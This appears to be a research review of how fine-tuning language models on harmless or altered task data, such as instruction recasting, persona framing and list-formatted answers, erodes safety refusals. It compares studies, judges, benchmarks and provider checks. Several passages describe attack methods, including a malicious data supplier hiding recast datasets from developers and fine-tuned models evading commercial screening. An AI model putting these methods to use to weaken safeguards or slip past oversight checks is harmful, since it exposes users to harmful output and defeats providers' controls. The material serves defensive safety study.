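LLaMA-2 7B had barely learned the WinoGrande task. It scored 50.91% before training, and guessing between the two options gives 50%. Its unchanged safety is therefore weak evidence of what happens when fine-tuning works. On HellaSwag, both models reached almost the same accuracy, but their attack success rates were 0% and 21.43%, so too little training cannot explain the gap.

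A high learning rate does not always reduce safety much, either. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) also trained at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and used Llama Guard 3 as a judge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K for up to five epochs, and the share of harmful answers rose only from 5.11% to 6.93%. In the other study, the slightly older Llama3-8B reached 30.96% after one epoch on the same dataset. The two studies differ in model version, test requests and length of training, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

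Mistral's weak starting safety explains most of what happened to it. Zhang and colleagues single it out for substantial losses even at the lower learning rate, but it already answered nearly two thirds of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning. The original claim was that honest users are unlikely to turn a safe model into a harmful one, and Mistral was not a safe model. Its results therefore don't contradict a finding about LLaMA-2, but they do show that weak protection erodes easily, which matters to the many developers who build on such models.

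The choice of test requests explains some of the remaining disagreement. Untuned LLaMA-3 8B scored 0% on Harmful Instructions in one study and 12.75% on DirectHarm4 in the other, although the judges also differed. A test that the untuned model never fails may be too easy to reveal a small loss of safety, because a model can become less inclined to refuse and still refuse every blunt request.

Other researchers have found safety losses in the same model that scored zero. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lyu and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B on GSM8K compromised its safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also reports higher attack success rates after ordinary training of LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral-7B on GSM8K, code and SST2 (a sentence classification dataset). However, a footnote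 in that paper links to the version of LLaMA-2 that Meta released without safety training. If the experiment used that version, the model would have refused few harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

The learning rate and the test requests could plausibly explain most of the disagreement over Llama models. The zero scores hold for a carefully aligned model, gentle training and blunt requests, so they do not show that ordinary task data is safe in general.

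### Earlier results for different kinds of task

Part of this dispute could already have arisen in 2024, when Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues compared four kinds of ordinary training data in *Multitask Mayhem*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama3.1-8B on 1,000 examples each of summarisation, code, French-to-English translation and stock-market sentiment classification. They then sent the models 205 harmful prompts, split about equally between requests to write text, write code, translate and classify. GPT-4o judged whether the models had answered or refused.

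The untuned models refused every request for harmful text, and no fine-tuned model answered more than 4% of them (two of the 50 prompts). But after training on ordinary code, Llama3.1-8B answered 90.2% of the harmful coding requests, up from 39.2%, and all of the translation requests, up from 29.4%. The same training raised GPT-4o-mini's rate on coding requests from 12% to 48%, and translation training raised its rate on classification requests from 51.8% to 91.1%.

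Ordinary training did not make every model more compliant with every kind of request. Translation training lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on coding requests from 12% to 6%, and Gemini's from 8% to zero. But a test with only requests for harmful text would have missed nearly all of the safety losses that did occur.

The translation and classification scores are limited evidence of harm because the judge counted any answer to a harmful prompt as a success. Jan and colleagues drew many of the prompts from collections of hateful or biased statements. Translating or labelling such a statement is less clearly harmful than writing malware, and a content moderator might want a model to do it. The figures also contain a small error, since no whole number of the 49 translation prompts comes to 29.4%, but a mistake of one or two prompts would not change the overall pattern.

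### One-letter replies that look unsafe

Many task datasets train a model to reply with a single letter or word. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this can make safety scores unreliable. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and four task datasets: GSM8K, BoolQ, ARC (multiple-choice school science) and Science10k (science questions with written reasoning). They trained each combination of model and dataset for five epochs under four LoRA settings, and tested each saved version on 1,840 unsafe questions from several public benchmarks.

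The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 marked as harmful. For each fine-tuned model, it uses the version with the highest task accuracy, because a developer would most likely choose that one.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.39% | 5.11% | 27.01% | 6.80% |
| GSM8K | 11.23% | 6.93% | 8.46% | 7.03% |
| Science10k | 10.76% | 3.62% | 14.15% | 5.71% |
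| ARC | 10.65% | 6.51% | 48.74% | 35.76% |
| BoolQ | 17.14% | 7.78% | 5.18% | 7.10% |

Most of the changes are small, and five of the sixteen are improvements. The two large increases are both for Qwen models trained on ARC, where every correct answer is one letter. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies behind such scores and found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ often answered the safety questions the same way, with a stray letter or word.

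Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe. In one example, the user claimed to have killed a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on BoolQ, replied "FALSE", while the untuned model opened with a refusal but then offered tips. Llama Guard marked both replies as unsafe, though only the untuned model's could have helped anyone. The researchers suggest that Llama Guard fails here because such exchanges look unlike anything in its training data.

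To measure coherence, they calculated the perplexity of each reply with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. For a reply of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $q$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to each token after the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2 found the text as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low and disjointed text scores high. Among the versions of Qwen-3-4B, a higher average perplexity went with a higher harm score. Llama Guard had mistaken a loss of ability for a loss of safety, so the researchers recommend that anyone who reports safety scores for a fine-tuned model should report perplexity too.

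This problem could affect the results in *DataRx*, which come from the same judge and learning rate. If misjudged one-letter replies were behind the high scores, attack success rates should be higher after training on the three tasks that ask the model to pick an option (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MedQA) than after training on the four that call for longer answers. But the average for the three tasks is lower with Llama3 (17.6% against 22.2%) and Mistral (75.8% against 81.0%), and nearly equal with Qwen2.5 (19.7% against 18.6%). Judge error may have inflated individual scores, particularly the 21.43% on HellaSwag, but it cannot explain why Llama3 reached 30.96% after training on worked mathematics problems.

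### Disagreements between judges and between benchmarks

Llama Guard classifies an answer as harmful or not, while other judges assess whether the model complied with the request. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the compliance judge from SORRY-Bench on models trained on Alpaca, where the replies were long enough to make sense. Compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, because a model can engage with a dangerous request without giving a dangerous answer. The two measures agreed better for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, harm fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

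That split between the judges may explain why studies disagree about longer training. With Llama Guard as the judge, harm usually rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, which usually had the best task accuracy, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues used the SORRY-Bench judge, harm either kept rising or stayed high over five epochs. One of their models was also a Llama-3.2-1B, the size for which the two judges' scores showed opposing trends. But they trained on different data at a lower learning rate, so the judge may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

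If harm peaks early, experiments that stop after one epoch tend to overstate the risk to a developer who trains until accuracy stops improving. Both sides of the dispute over ordinary task data stopped after one epoch, but Eiras and colleagues also varied the number of epochs on PIQA. They found that further training on the ordinary data improved accuracy and left safety about the same.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether training made a model safer, even when the judge stays the same. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model gave far fewer harmful answers than the untuned model on questions from SORRY-Bench, but more on 500 plainly harmful questions from another benchmark, BeaverTails.

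### Random seeds and temperature

Even when the data, judge and benchmark stay fixed, the scores can vary considerably by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 14,624 examples from Dolly or Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices during training. They measured how many of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled.

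In the most extreme case, the Llama model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four epochs of training on Dolly. That is a difference of about 40 requests between two models that most papers would treat as the same. Scores also varied when a single model answered the same questions five times, and they varied more after fine-tuning than before.

Part of this second kind of variation depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. If the model gives token $j$ a raw score $z_j$, it picks that token with probability

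$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. A higher $T$ gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, including those that could begin a compliant answer instead of a refusal. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, although the ranges for different seeds overlapped. For Mistral, temperature made no clear difference.

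These experiments used instruction-following data, so the size of the variation may not be exactly the same for task datasets. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to versions without that training, which may never have refused reliably. A model that refuses firmly should vary less, because few of its answers are close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Still, a difference of a few points between two single training runs is weak evidence.

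Sampling temperature cannot explain why the studies disagree about whether unaltered task data lowers safety. Eiras and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, while Zhang and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which removes the randomness. If the higher temperature had any effect, it should have produced more harmful answers in the study by Eiras and colleagues, but that study found none.

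### Possible artefacts in the seven-dataset experiment

The largest effects of altered data are much too big to come from random seeds or judge error. Training on recast PIQA questions raised the attack success rate by more than 64 points, while the widest spread Fraser's team saw was nine points. A second model, LLaMA-3 8B, also reached 64.04% after the same training. Recast data teaches a model to reply in sentences, so one-letter replies are not the problem here. The human check of the judge found few errors, although it included no answers from models trained on PIQA.

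The smaller differences between alterations are less trustworthy. On OpenBookQA, another multiple-choice science dataset, persona framing gave an attack success rate of 34.23% and recasting gave 13.27%, but the two together gave only 4.04%. It would be strange if using both really protected the model. The recast runs had only about 50 examples, so at 32 examples per batch the model's weights changed about twice. The outcome may have depended heavily on which 50 examples the researchers drew, and they report one run for each combination.

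About 75 recast problems allow only two or three updates, which are very unlikely to destroy a skill. The collapse on GSM8K is therefore more likely to be a measurement error than a real loss of ability. The error was perhaps introduced when the researchers converted the test problems into commands.

The small number of updates also makes it unclear how much of the harm came from training. For PIQA, recasting produced its effect after roughly five updates with LoRA, whose added matrices initially have no influence on the model. Training could have caused the effect that quickly, since Qi and colleagues did serious damage in five updates with openly harmful examples. But the wording of the harmful test requests could also have contributed, especially where it included a persona. Sending the identically worded requests to the untuned model would separate the effects of wording and training.

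The zeros for ordinary data could mislead in the opposite direction from Llama Guard's errors. If a model answers every request with "B", a judge that checks for harmful content may rate it perfectly safe even though it never refuses. This probably did not happen on a large scale with LLaMA-2 7B. After ordinary training, it still gave harmful answers to 14–18% of Harmful Questions, close to its original rate, so it must still have been able to write full replies. The evidence is strongest for GSM8K, because its answers include written working and the model still gave harmful answers to 17% of Harmful Questions after training on it.

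LLaMA-3 8B's scores look more suspicious. Its score on Harmful Questions fell from 17% to zero after training on ordinary PIQA questions, and to 2% after persona framing. Multiple-choice questions about household tasks are unlikely to have improved its judgement. If it had started replying with option labels, its low attack success rate with persona framing might reflect broken replies rather than a newer model's stronger safety training. The weak results on BoolQ may have a similar cause. LLaMA-2 7B's score on Harmful Questions fell from 19% to zero after training with persona framing on the version of BoolQ that has only true-or-false answers.

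A simple control would show whether a low attack success rate reflects refusals or an inability to answer open-ended questions. Someone could ask each fine-tuned model harmless open-ended questions, such as how to bake bread, and sort its replies to the harmful ones into refusals, harmful answers and nonsense. A model that explains how to bake bread but declines to explain how to build a bomb still refuses harmful requests. If it replies "B" to both, its attack success rate of zero doesn't measure its safety.

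The unequal training affects the comparison of harm as well as accuracy. The model received about 500 updates on ordinary PIQA data, a hundred times as many as on the recast version. If harm rises early in training and falls later, the model trained on ordinary data might have been more harmful before anyone tested it. Training on the same 160 or so questions in their ordinary form, with the same number of updates and several random seeds, would show whether recasting itself caused the harm. Repeating both versions at the higher learning rate would then show how much of the difference remains under the settings ordinary customers use.

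## Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

LLaMA-2 7B answered nearly two thirds of a set of harmful requests after training on about 160 harmless questions about household physics, in recast form. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this kind of damage. The model may forget its safety training, or learn to prioritize following instructions. Its refusals may depend on the first few words of a reply, which training easily changes. Some harmless examples may push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones, or train the model to answer requests that it would have refused. More than one of these explanations could be true. Nearly all the evidence comes from instruction-following data.

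### Forgetting, and putting instructions first

Eiras and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on instruction-following data makes a model forget how to refuse. Such data contains examples of helping but none of refusing, so the model may learn to follow any instruction, even a harmful one. They tried instruction recasting, which makes task questions look like instructions, because they expected it to have the same effect. The harm they measured fits this explanation, but it also fits others.

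Fraser and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from new content or from training itself. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama-3.2-1B's own, then fine-tuned that model on them with five random seeds. The model fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it became safer after one epoch but ended slightly less safe than it began. The mechanics of fine-tuning, such as LoRA or weight compression, therefore cannot explain most of the damage.

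The mathematics of training makes this result unsurprising. If a model with weights $\theta$ draws an answer $y$ to a question $x$ from its own probabilities, the average gradient (the direction in which training would move the weights) is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

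Training a model on its own answers does not initially shift it in any consistent direction. But these answers differ from the original ones in content, style and opening words, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters for refusal. Fraser and colleagues attribute the weakened refusal to "the content and/or format" of the data.

Novelty alone does not explain the task dataset results well. A chat model would rarely answer a question with only an option letter, but training LLaMA-2 7B on ordinary multiple-choice data left its attack success rate (ASR) on Harmful Instructions at 0%. The recast answers did far more harm, even though their style was probably closer to what LLaMA-2 7B would have written. They were generated by LLaMA-2 13B, a larger model from the same series. The closeness in style is an inference, because no study has measured how probable either kind of answer was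 under the 7B model.

"Forgetting" may also be the wrong word, because a model could still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives evidence that a model can continue a harmful answer while its internal state still carries a strong signal that the answer is harmful. Partway through a reply, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examined the model's internal state there. The further the reply had gone, the more clearly that state distinguished harmful from harmless text.

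*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that routes the model towards refusal. This would explain why safety is easily lost but can be recovered. If so, an altered dataset would leave the model's knowledge of harm intact but stop that knowledge from affecting its replies.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that alignment mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

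$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by reducing only $p(h_1 \mid x)$. The model would then rarely begin a harmful answer but would continue one that had already begun.

Several measurements support this account. The safety-trained version of LLaMA-2 7B opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting a reply with a refusal phrase can also make a model look safe without safety training. The version without that training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers made its replies begin with one of five refusal phrases.

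They also fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 openly harmful examples and compared its predictions before and after. Its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most, and the ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six weight updates. In a more direct test, they changed the training objective to discourage changes in the model's predictions for the first five tokens of each reply much more strongly than for later ones. The table gives the ASR of LLaMA-2 7B on the 330 requests from Qi's 2023 study, averaged over three runs.

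| Training data | Before training | Standard training | First tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Persona framing | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| SAMSum (summaries of conversations) | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The protected model still learned its tasks. Its scores on the summaries and database queries stayed within two points of those from standard training, although accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. The experiment shows that keeping the opening of the response intact prevents most of the harm, but training may also change the model's later predictions. Such changes would be hard to detect here, because a model that still starts with "I cannot" will usually look safe regardless.

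If refusal is vulnerable because it is shallow, deeper refusal should last longer under fine-tuning. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful response. This model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless datasets, but fine-tuning on openly harmful data still made it unsafe.

How developers carry out safety training may also affect how shallow it is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with a version that does this in stages. The staged version raised the average suppression of unsafe text from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, measured between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies.

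However, the first few tokens cannot explain every case. In work on safety offset learning, Wang, Hu and colleagues cite an attack by Kazdan and colleagues (2026) that uses harmless requests and gets past defences that protect only the opening tokens.

### Harmless examples that move the weights like harmful ones

A harmless example can make harmful answers more likely if both call for similar changes to the weights. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used a standard approximation to estimate this. One training step on an example $z$ reduces the model's loss on another example $z'$ by about

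$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z')$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $z$ is a harmless question and $z'$ is a harmful request with a harmful answer. If the product is positive, a training step on the harmless question makes the harmful answer more probable.

A search of Alpaca and Dolly for the harmless examples most similar to harmful ones turned up lists, bullet points and mathematics unusually often. These formats were then tested directly by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on sets of 100 Alpaca examples, with five random seeds for each set. GPT-3.5 judged the model's responses to the 520 requests that Eiras and colleagues call Harmful Instructions.

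| 100 examples from Alpaca | Mean ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 13.0% | 8.6 |
| Requests for lists | 39.4% | 7.0 |
| Mathematics and unit conversion | 56.3% | 10.0 |
| The random selection with its answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% | 5.4 |

The last row is especially relevant to altered datasets because the questions stayed the same and only the layout of the answers changed. He et al. describe the result as a doubling, but the ASR more than quadrupled in their figures. They suggest that starting a reply with a list number shifts the model's opening words away from a refusal, which overlaps with the first-token explanation.

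The mathematics result is less consistent. He and colleagues found an ASR of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5, after training on 100 random GSM8K problems. Eiras and colleagues found 0% for the same model and requests after training on ordinary GSM8K data, and Qi, Panda and colleagues found 3.3% on other requests. He and colleagues used a higher learning rate than Eiras and colleagues and made five passes over their small sample, for a total of only 25 updates. If harm peaks early and then fades, as some of the longer runs above suggest, their experiment may have stopped near the peak.

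Similarity to harmful examples was also a poor predictor by itself. The average similarity was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction and 0 means no relation. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly by this measure alone, the 100 most similar examples produced an ASR of 4.9% and the 100 least similar produced 47.9%, the reverse of what they expected.

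The ranking improved when it also accounted for how far each example was from a refusal of the same harmful requests. The top 100 then gave 53.3% and the bottom 100 gave 17.5%. The experiment did not test why, but a likely reason is that a harmful answer and a refusal of the same request share a subject, so comparing them isolates the difference between complying and refusing.

### Drift over the course of training

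Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights throughout training instead of estimating the effect of a single step. They first trained copies of each model on harmful answers and recorded how the weights changed, which gave them a "danger direction". Further safety training gave them a "safety direction". They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured how far it had moved along each direction $V$ by step $t$:

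$$p(t) = \frac{\langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\; V \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_0$ and $\theta_t$ are the model's weights before training and at step $t$. The researchers did this for Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2 7B on 5,000 examples each from Dolly and Alpaca. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction, while safety declined.

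When Qwen3-8B was trained on Dolly, most of the weight movement came early, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. This suggests that a model can tolerate some drift and then lose its safety quickly, so a little extra training could make it much less safe.

The near-zero movement along the safety direction does not rule out forgetting. That direction came from extra training on an already aligned model, and the original alignment may have changed the weights differently, so undoing it would not necessarily move the model backwards along the safety direction. The danger and safety directions also came from different training methods. The harmful and harmless data both taught the model to reproduce a given answer, whereas the safety data taught it to prefer one reply over another. Some of the drift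 towards danger may therefore be a general effect of learning to reproduce answers.

The weight comparison by Wang, Hu and colleagues gives some support to this objection. They compared how one group of weights changed after training on ordinary harmless instructions, on harmless data that weakened refusal, and on openly harmful data. The changes from one harmful dataset had a similarity of 0.29 to those from ordinary instructions and 0.30 to those from the harmless data that weakened refusal. For a second harmful dataset, the similarities were 0.11 and 0.14. The gaps were larger in the 5% of weights where the two harmless datasets differed most, but even there the similarities to harmful training were no higher than 0.23.

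Wang, Zhang and colleagues also scored each harmless example by how much more a training step on it would move the model towards danger than towards safety. They divided the examples by score into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate model on each group. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ASR fell steadily from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. On one set of scores for Dolly, it fell from 45.27% to 0.36% for LLaMA-2 7B. The gradient ranking by He and colleagues gave a steady decline in only one of six comparisons.

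These results are better evidence that the direction of weight changes can predict harm than that it causes harm. A reward model that rated the safety of each example from its text alone separated the highest and lowest groups almost as well, with an average gap of 43.76 points compared with 49.86 for the weight-based scores. The reward model was much worse at ordering the groups in between, but its result at the extremes suggests that some of the danger may lie in features visible in the text, even when no example is openly harmful.

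### Training against the model's own refusals

Wang, Hu and colleagues explain the damage by comparing how a model would have responded to a request with the response in its training data. A harmful example trains the model to answer a request it would have refused. A harmless example can have the same effect if the model would have refused it by mistake. The researchers call it safety offset learning when this weakened tendency to refuse carries over to harmful requests.

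To test this, they prepared four datasets with the same 100 harmless answers but different inputs, which Llama-3.1-8B refused at different rates before training. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset for 250 updates, then had a judge score each copy's answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Inputs refused before training | Mean harm score after training |
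|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The untuned model scored 1.01, and training on the original instructions with the same answers gave 1.00. Four unrelated scores would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. But the researchers used a single random seed, and another seed could easily reverse the small gap between 1.62 and 1.72. More than half of the total increase also came between the 6% and 18% datasets.

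A high initial refusal rate was not enough to make a dataset harmful. In another experiment with nine datasets, this rate had almost no relation to later harm, with a rank correlation of 0.10. For example, the model initially refused 94% of the inputs in one dataset and 91% in another. After training on the first, it answered 5% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 69% after training on the second.

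The inputs that did little damage shared a predictable surface cue. The model could learn to disregard that cue and leave its other refusals unchanged. Without such a cue, it had no easy way to treat the inputs as a special case, so it could fit the answers only by refusing less in general. Datasets with a predictable cue never raised the figure above 17%, even when the model had initially refused every input. Removing the cue made little difference if initial refusals were uncommon. One dataset without the cue had an initial refusal rate of 33%, and its figure was only 11%.

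The nine datasets also had one seed each, and all the models in the study were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the same two conditions would hold for a large commercial model.

If the damage comes from replacing refusals with answers, training on the same inputs with refusals as the replies should preserve safety. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained two models this way as a control. Both refused every harmful request, but they also refused 100% and 66.5% of a set of harmless ones. With so many harmless requests refused, the test could not establish whether the explanation is right, and the researchers reported the control as unresolved.

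Harmless data can also do some damage when the model refuses few of the examples before training. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested 100 examples that He's method had selected from Alpaca. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused only 2% of them. After training on them, its mean harm score on HarmBench was 2.24, compared with 1.69 after training on ordinary Alpaca data. The selected examples had little effect on the two smaller models.

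### Instruction recasting and persona framing

No study has tested these explanations on recast task data, so any account of why recasting works is an inference. Gradual forgetting seems the least likely explanation. Training LLaMA-2 7B on ordinary PIQA questions did not raise its attack success rate, even though it took a hundred times as many updates as training on the recast version. If training on anything other than refusals were enough to erase safety, the longer run should have done more damage.

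A combination of instruction-following and changed opening words fits the results better. A model trained to reply with an option letter learns an opening that is unlikely to develop into a harmful answer. Recast data trains the model to respond to a command with a full sentence that complies, and the same kind of opening could lead into an answer to a dangerous command. The experiment with Alpaca answers rewritten as lists suggests that the form of the answer alone can be enough to weaken refusal. But recasting also changes the question, and only an experiment that changed one at a time could separate their effects.

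Safety offset learning could also explain the result if LLaMA-2 7B would have refused many of the recast questions before fine-tuning. The model refused 78% of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so it might also have refused household questions about knives, flames or cleaning products. Eiras and colleagues note that the recast examples vary slightly in wording, so they may lack the kind of fixed cue that limits the damage. Giving the recast questions to the untuned model and counting its refusals would test this explanation. If it refused almost none, safety offset learning could not account for the result.

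There is more direct evidence that persona framing weakens refusal by changing the opening words of the model's answers. The examples in that experiment trained the model to begin its answers with an affirmative phrase, and protecting the first tokens reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of persona framing from 79.5% to 8.1%. Those examples were not task data, so the result may not fully carry over to a dataset such as PIQA.

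The role is a fixed cue, so the model may learn to obey only when it is present, as the earlier comparison of persona results suggested. Testing one fine-tuned model on the same harmful requests with and without the role would show whether this happens.

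## Evidence from commercial services and published models

Eiras and colleagues also used their altered data to fine-tune GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, which can reject a training file or refuse to deploy the fine-tuned model. To limit the cost, they used only PIQA, a dataset of two-option questions about everyday physical goals.

### The GPT-3.5 experiment

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the 520 requests in Harmful Instructions, and the accuracy on PIQA.

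| Training data | ASR | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 0 | 83.61% |
| Ordinary PIQA | 0.19% | 1 | 86.89% |
| Persona framing | 55.96% | 291 | 83.91% |
| Recasting | 29.42% | 153 | 76.12% |
| Recasting and persona | 28.27% | 147 | 61.75% |

The service accepted every version of the dataset, and the models trained on the altered versions each answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. The model trained on the ordinary version gave only one harmful answer, so the questions themselves barely weakened safety at these settings.

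On one model, persona framing did nearly twice as much harm as recasting. On LLaMA-3 8B, with the same dataset, recasting did the damage and persona framing did almost none. A provider therefore can't judge how dangerous an alteration is from its effect on someone else's model. Combining the two alterations did no more harm than recasting alone. Similarly, on OpenBookQA the combination did the least harm of the three.

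The accuracy figures seem to come from a small sample of 183 questions, a tenth of PIQA's validation set. The scores for the untuned model and the models tuned on the ordinary data and the combined alteration match 153, 159 and 113 correct answers out of 183. The other two scores do not fit that total, perhaps because the program left out replies it could not parse. With 183 questions, chance alone could move a score near 84% by about five points in either direction. Ordinary fine-tuning gained only six correct answers over the untuned model, and the score for persona framing cannot be distinguished from either.

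A malicious supplier might find it harder to hide the attack from a developer tuning GPT-3.5 than from one tuning LLaMA-2 7B. Training LLaMA-2 7B on recast PIQA data still raised its accuracy above the untuned model's, so a developer might have been satisfied with the data. GPT-3.5 already answered most of the questions correctly, and training on recast data lowered its accuracy by about seven points. Combining recasting with persona framing left it within 12 points of guessing. Only persona framing by itself kept accuracy level, and anyone who opened the file would notice the repeated role. These problems matter less to a dishonest customer who wants the harmful answers, but Eiras and colleagues point out that the attacker cannot control which harmful requests the model will answer or guarantee that the effect is stable.

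Adding format-matched safety data also prevented the harm in these runs. The researchers warned that later tests of the same service could give different results, because outsiders cannot see how the provider trains the model or when it changes the process.

Nobody can now repeat the experiment on the same service. OpenAI's October date for removing fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo has passed, and by mid-November they were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns. In a later study, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) report that versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 evaded the existing checks when tuned on harmless-looking data, but none of their attacks used an altered task dataset.

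### What the providers check

OpenAI's published checks concentrate on the finished model. According to the June 2026 version of its guide, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed. Honest developers can use this information to correct their data, but dishonest customers receive it too. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

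The guide does not give the thresholds or the test requests, or explain whether OpenAI words the requests to match the customer's training data. If the requests leave out the role used in that data, the test may miss persona framing.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. The page describing these checks, *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, dates from when GPT-4o was among the newest models that Azure customers could fine-tune. After training, an automated system simulates a conversation with the model and measures how often the replies contain such content. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and the page does not state them. Microsoft stores only the final verdict on whether the customer may deploy the model.

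None of these four categories explicitly includes fraud or malware. In Qi's experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusal more on those subjects than on most others, so a check limited to the four categories could miss part of the damage. OpenAI's category for illicit advice matches those subjects more closely.

In its sample message to a customer whose model fails, Microsoft recommends reviewing the training data and resubmitting the job. This helps if the file contains harmful examples, but a developer who had unknowingly bought a recast dataset would find nothing harmful to remove.

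In 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, began letting customers fine-tune Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error for jobs in which automated tests find material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms, and advises customers who see it to check their dataset against Anthropic's usage policies. This advice has the same weakness as Microsoft's, because harmless questions about household physics do not breach a usage policy, however they are formatted.

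AWS also monitors how customers use models. Its classifiers assign a type of harm and a confidence level to a model's input and output text. AWS says this monitoring "may include" models fine-tuned on Bedrock, but does not promise to check every one.

The rules on keeping this traffic vary by model. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed the company to keep traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection after the event. This covered flagged traffic from most OpenAI models and all traffic from Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two recent Anthropic models.

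Monitoring can catch misuse that other checks against altered task data miss. The training examples are harmless, and the finished model may behave well in a standard test, but a customer who wants instructions for a crime eventually has to ask for them. A classifier can recognise that request regardless of the training data, unless the customer disguises the request too. If a supplier has misled the developer, however, monitoring may catch harmful answers only after the product has reached the public.

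### Which models customers can still fine-tune

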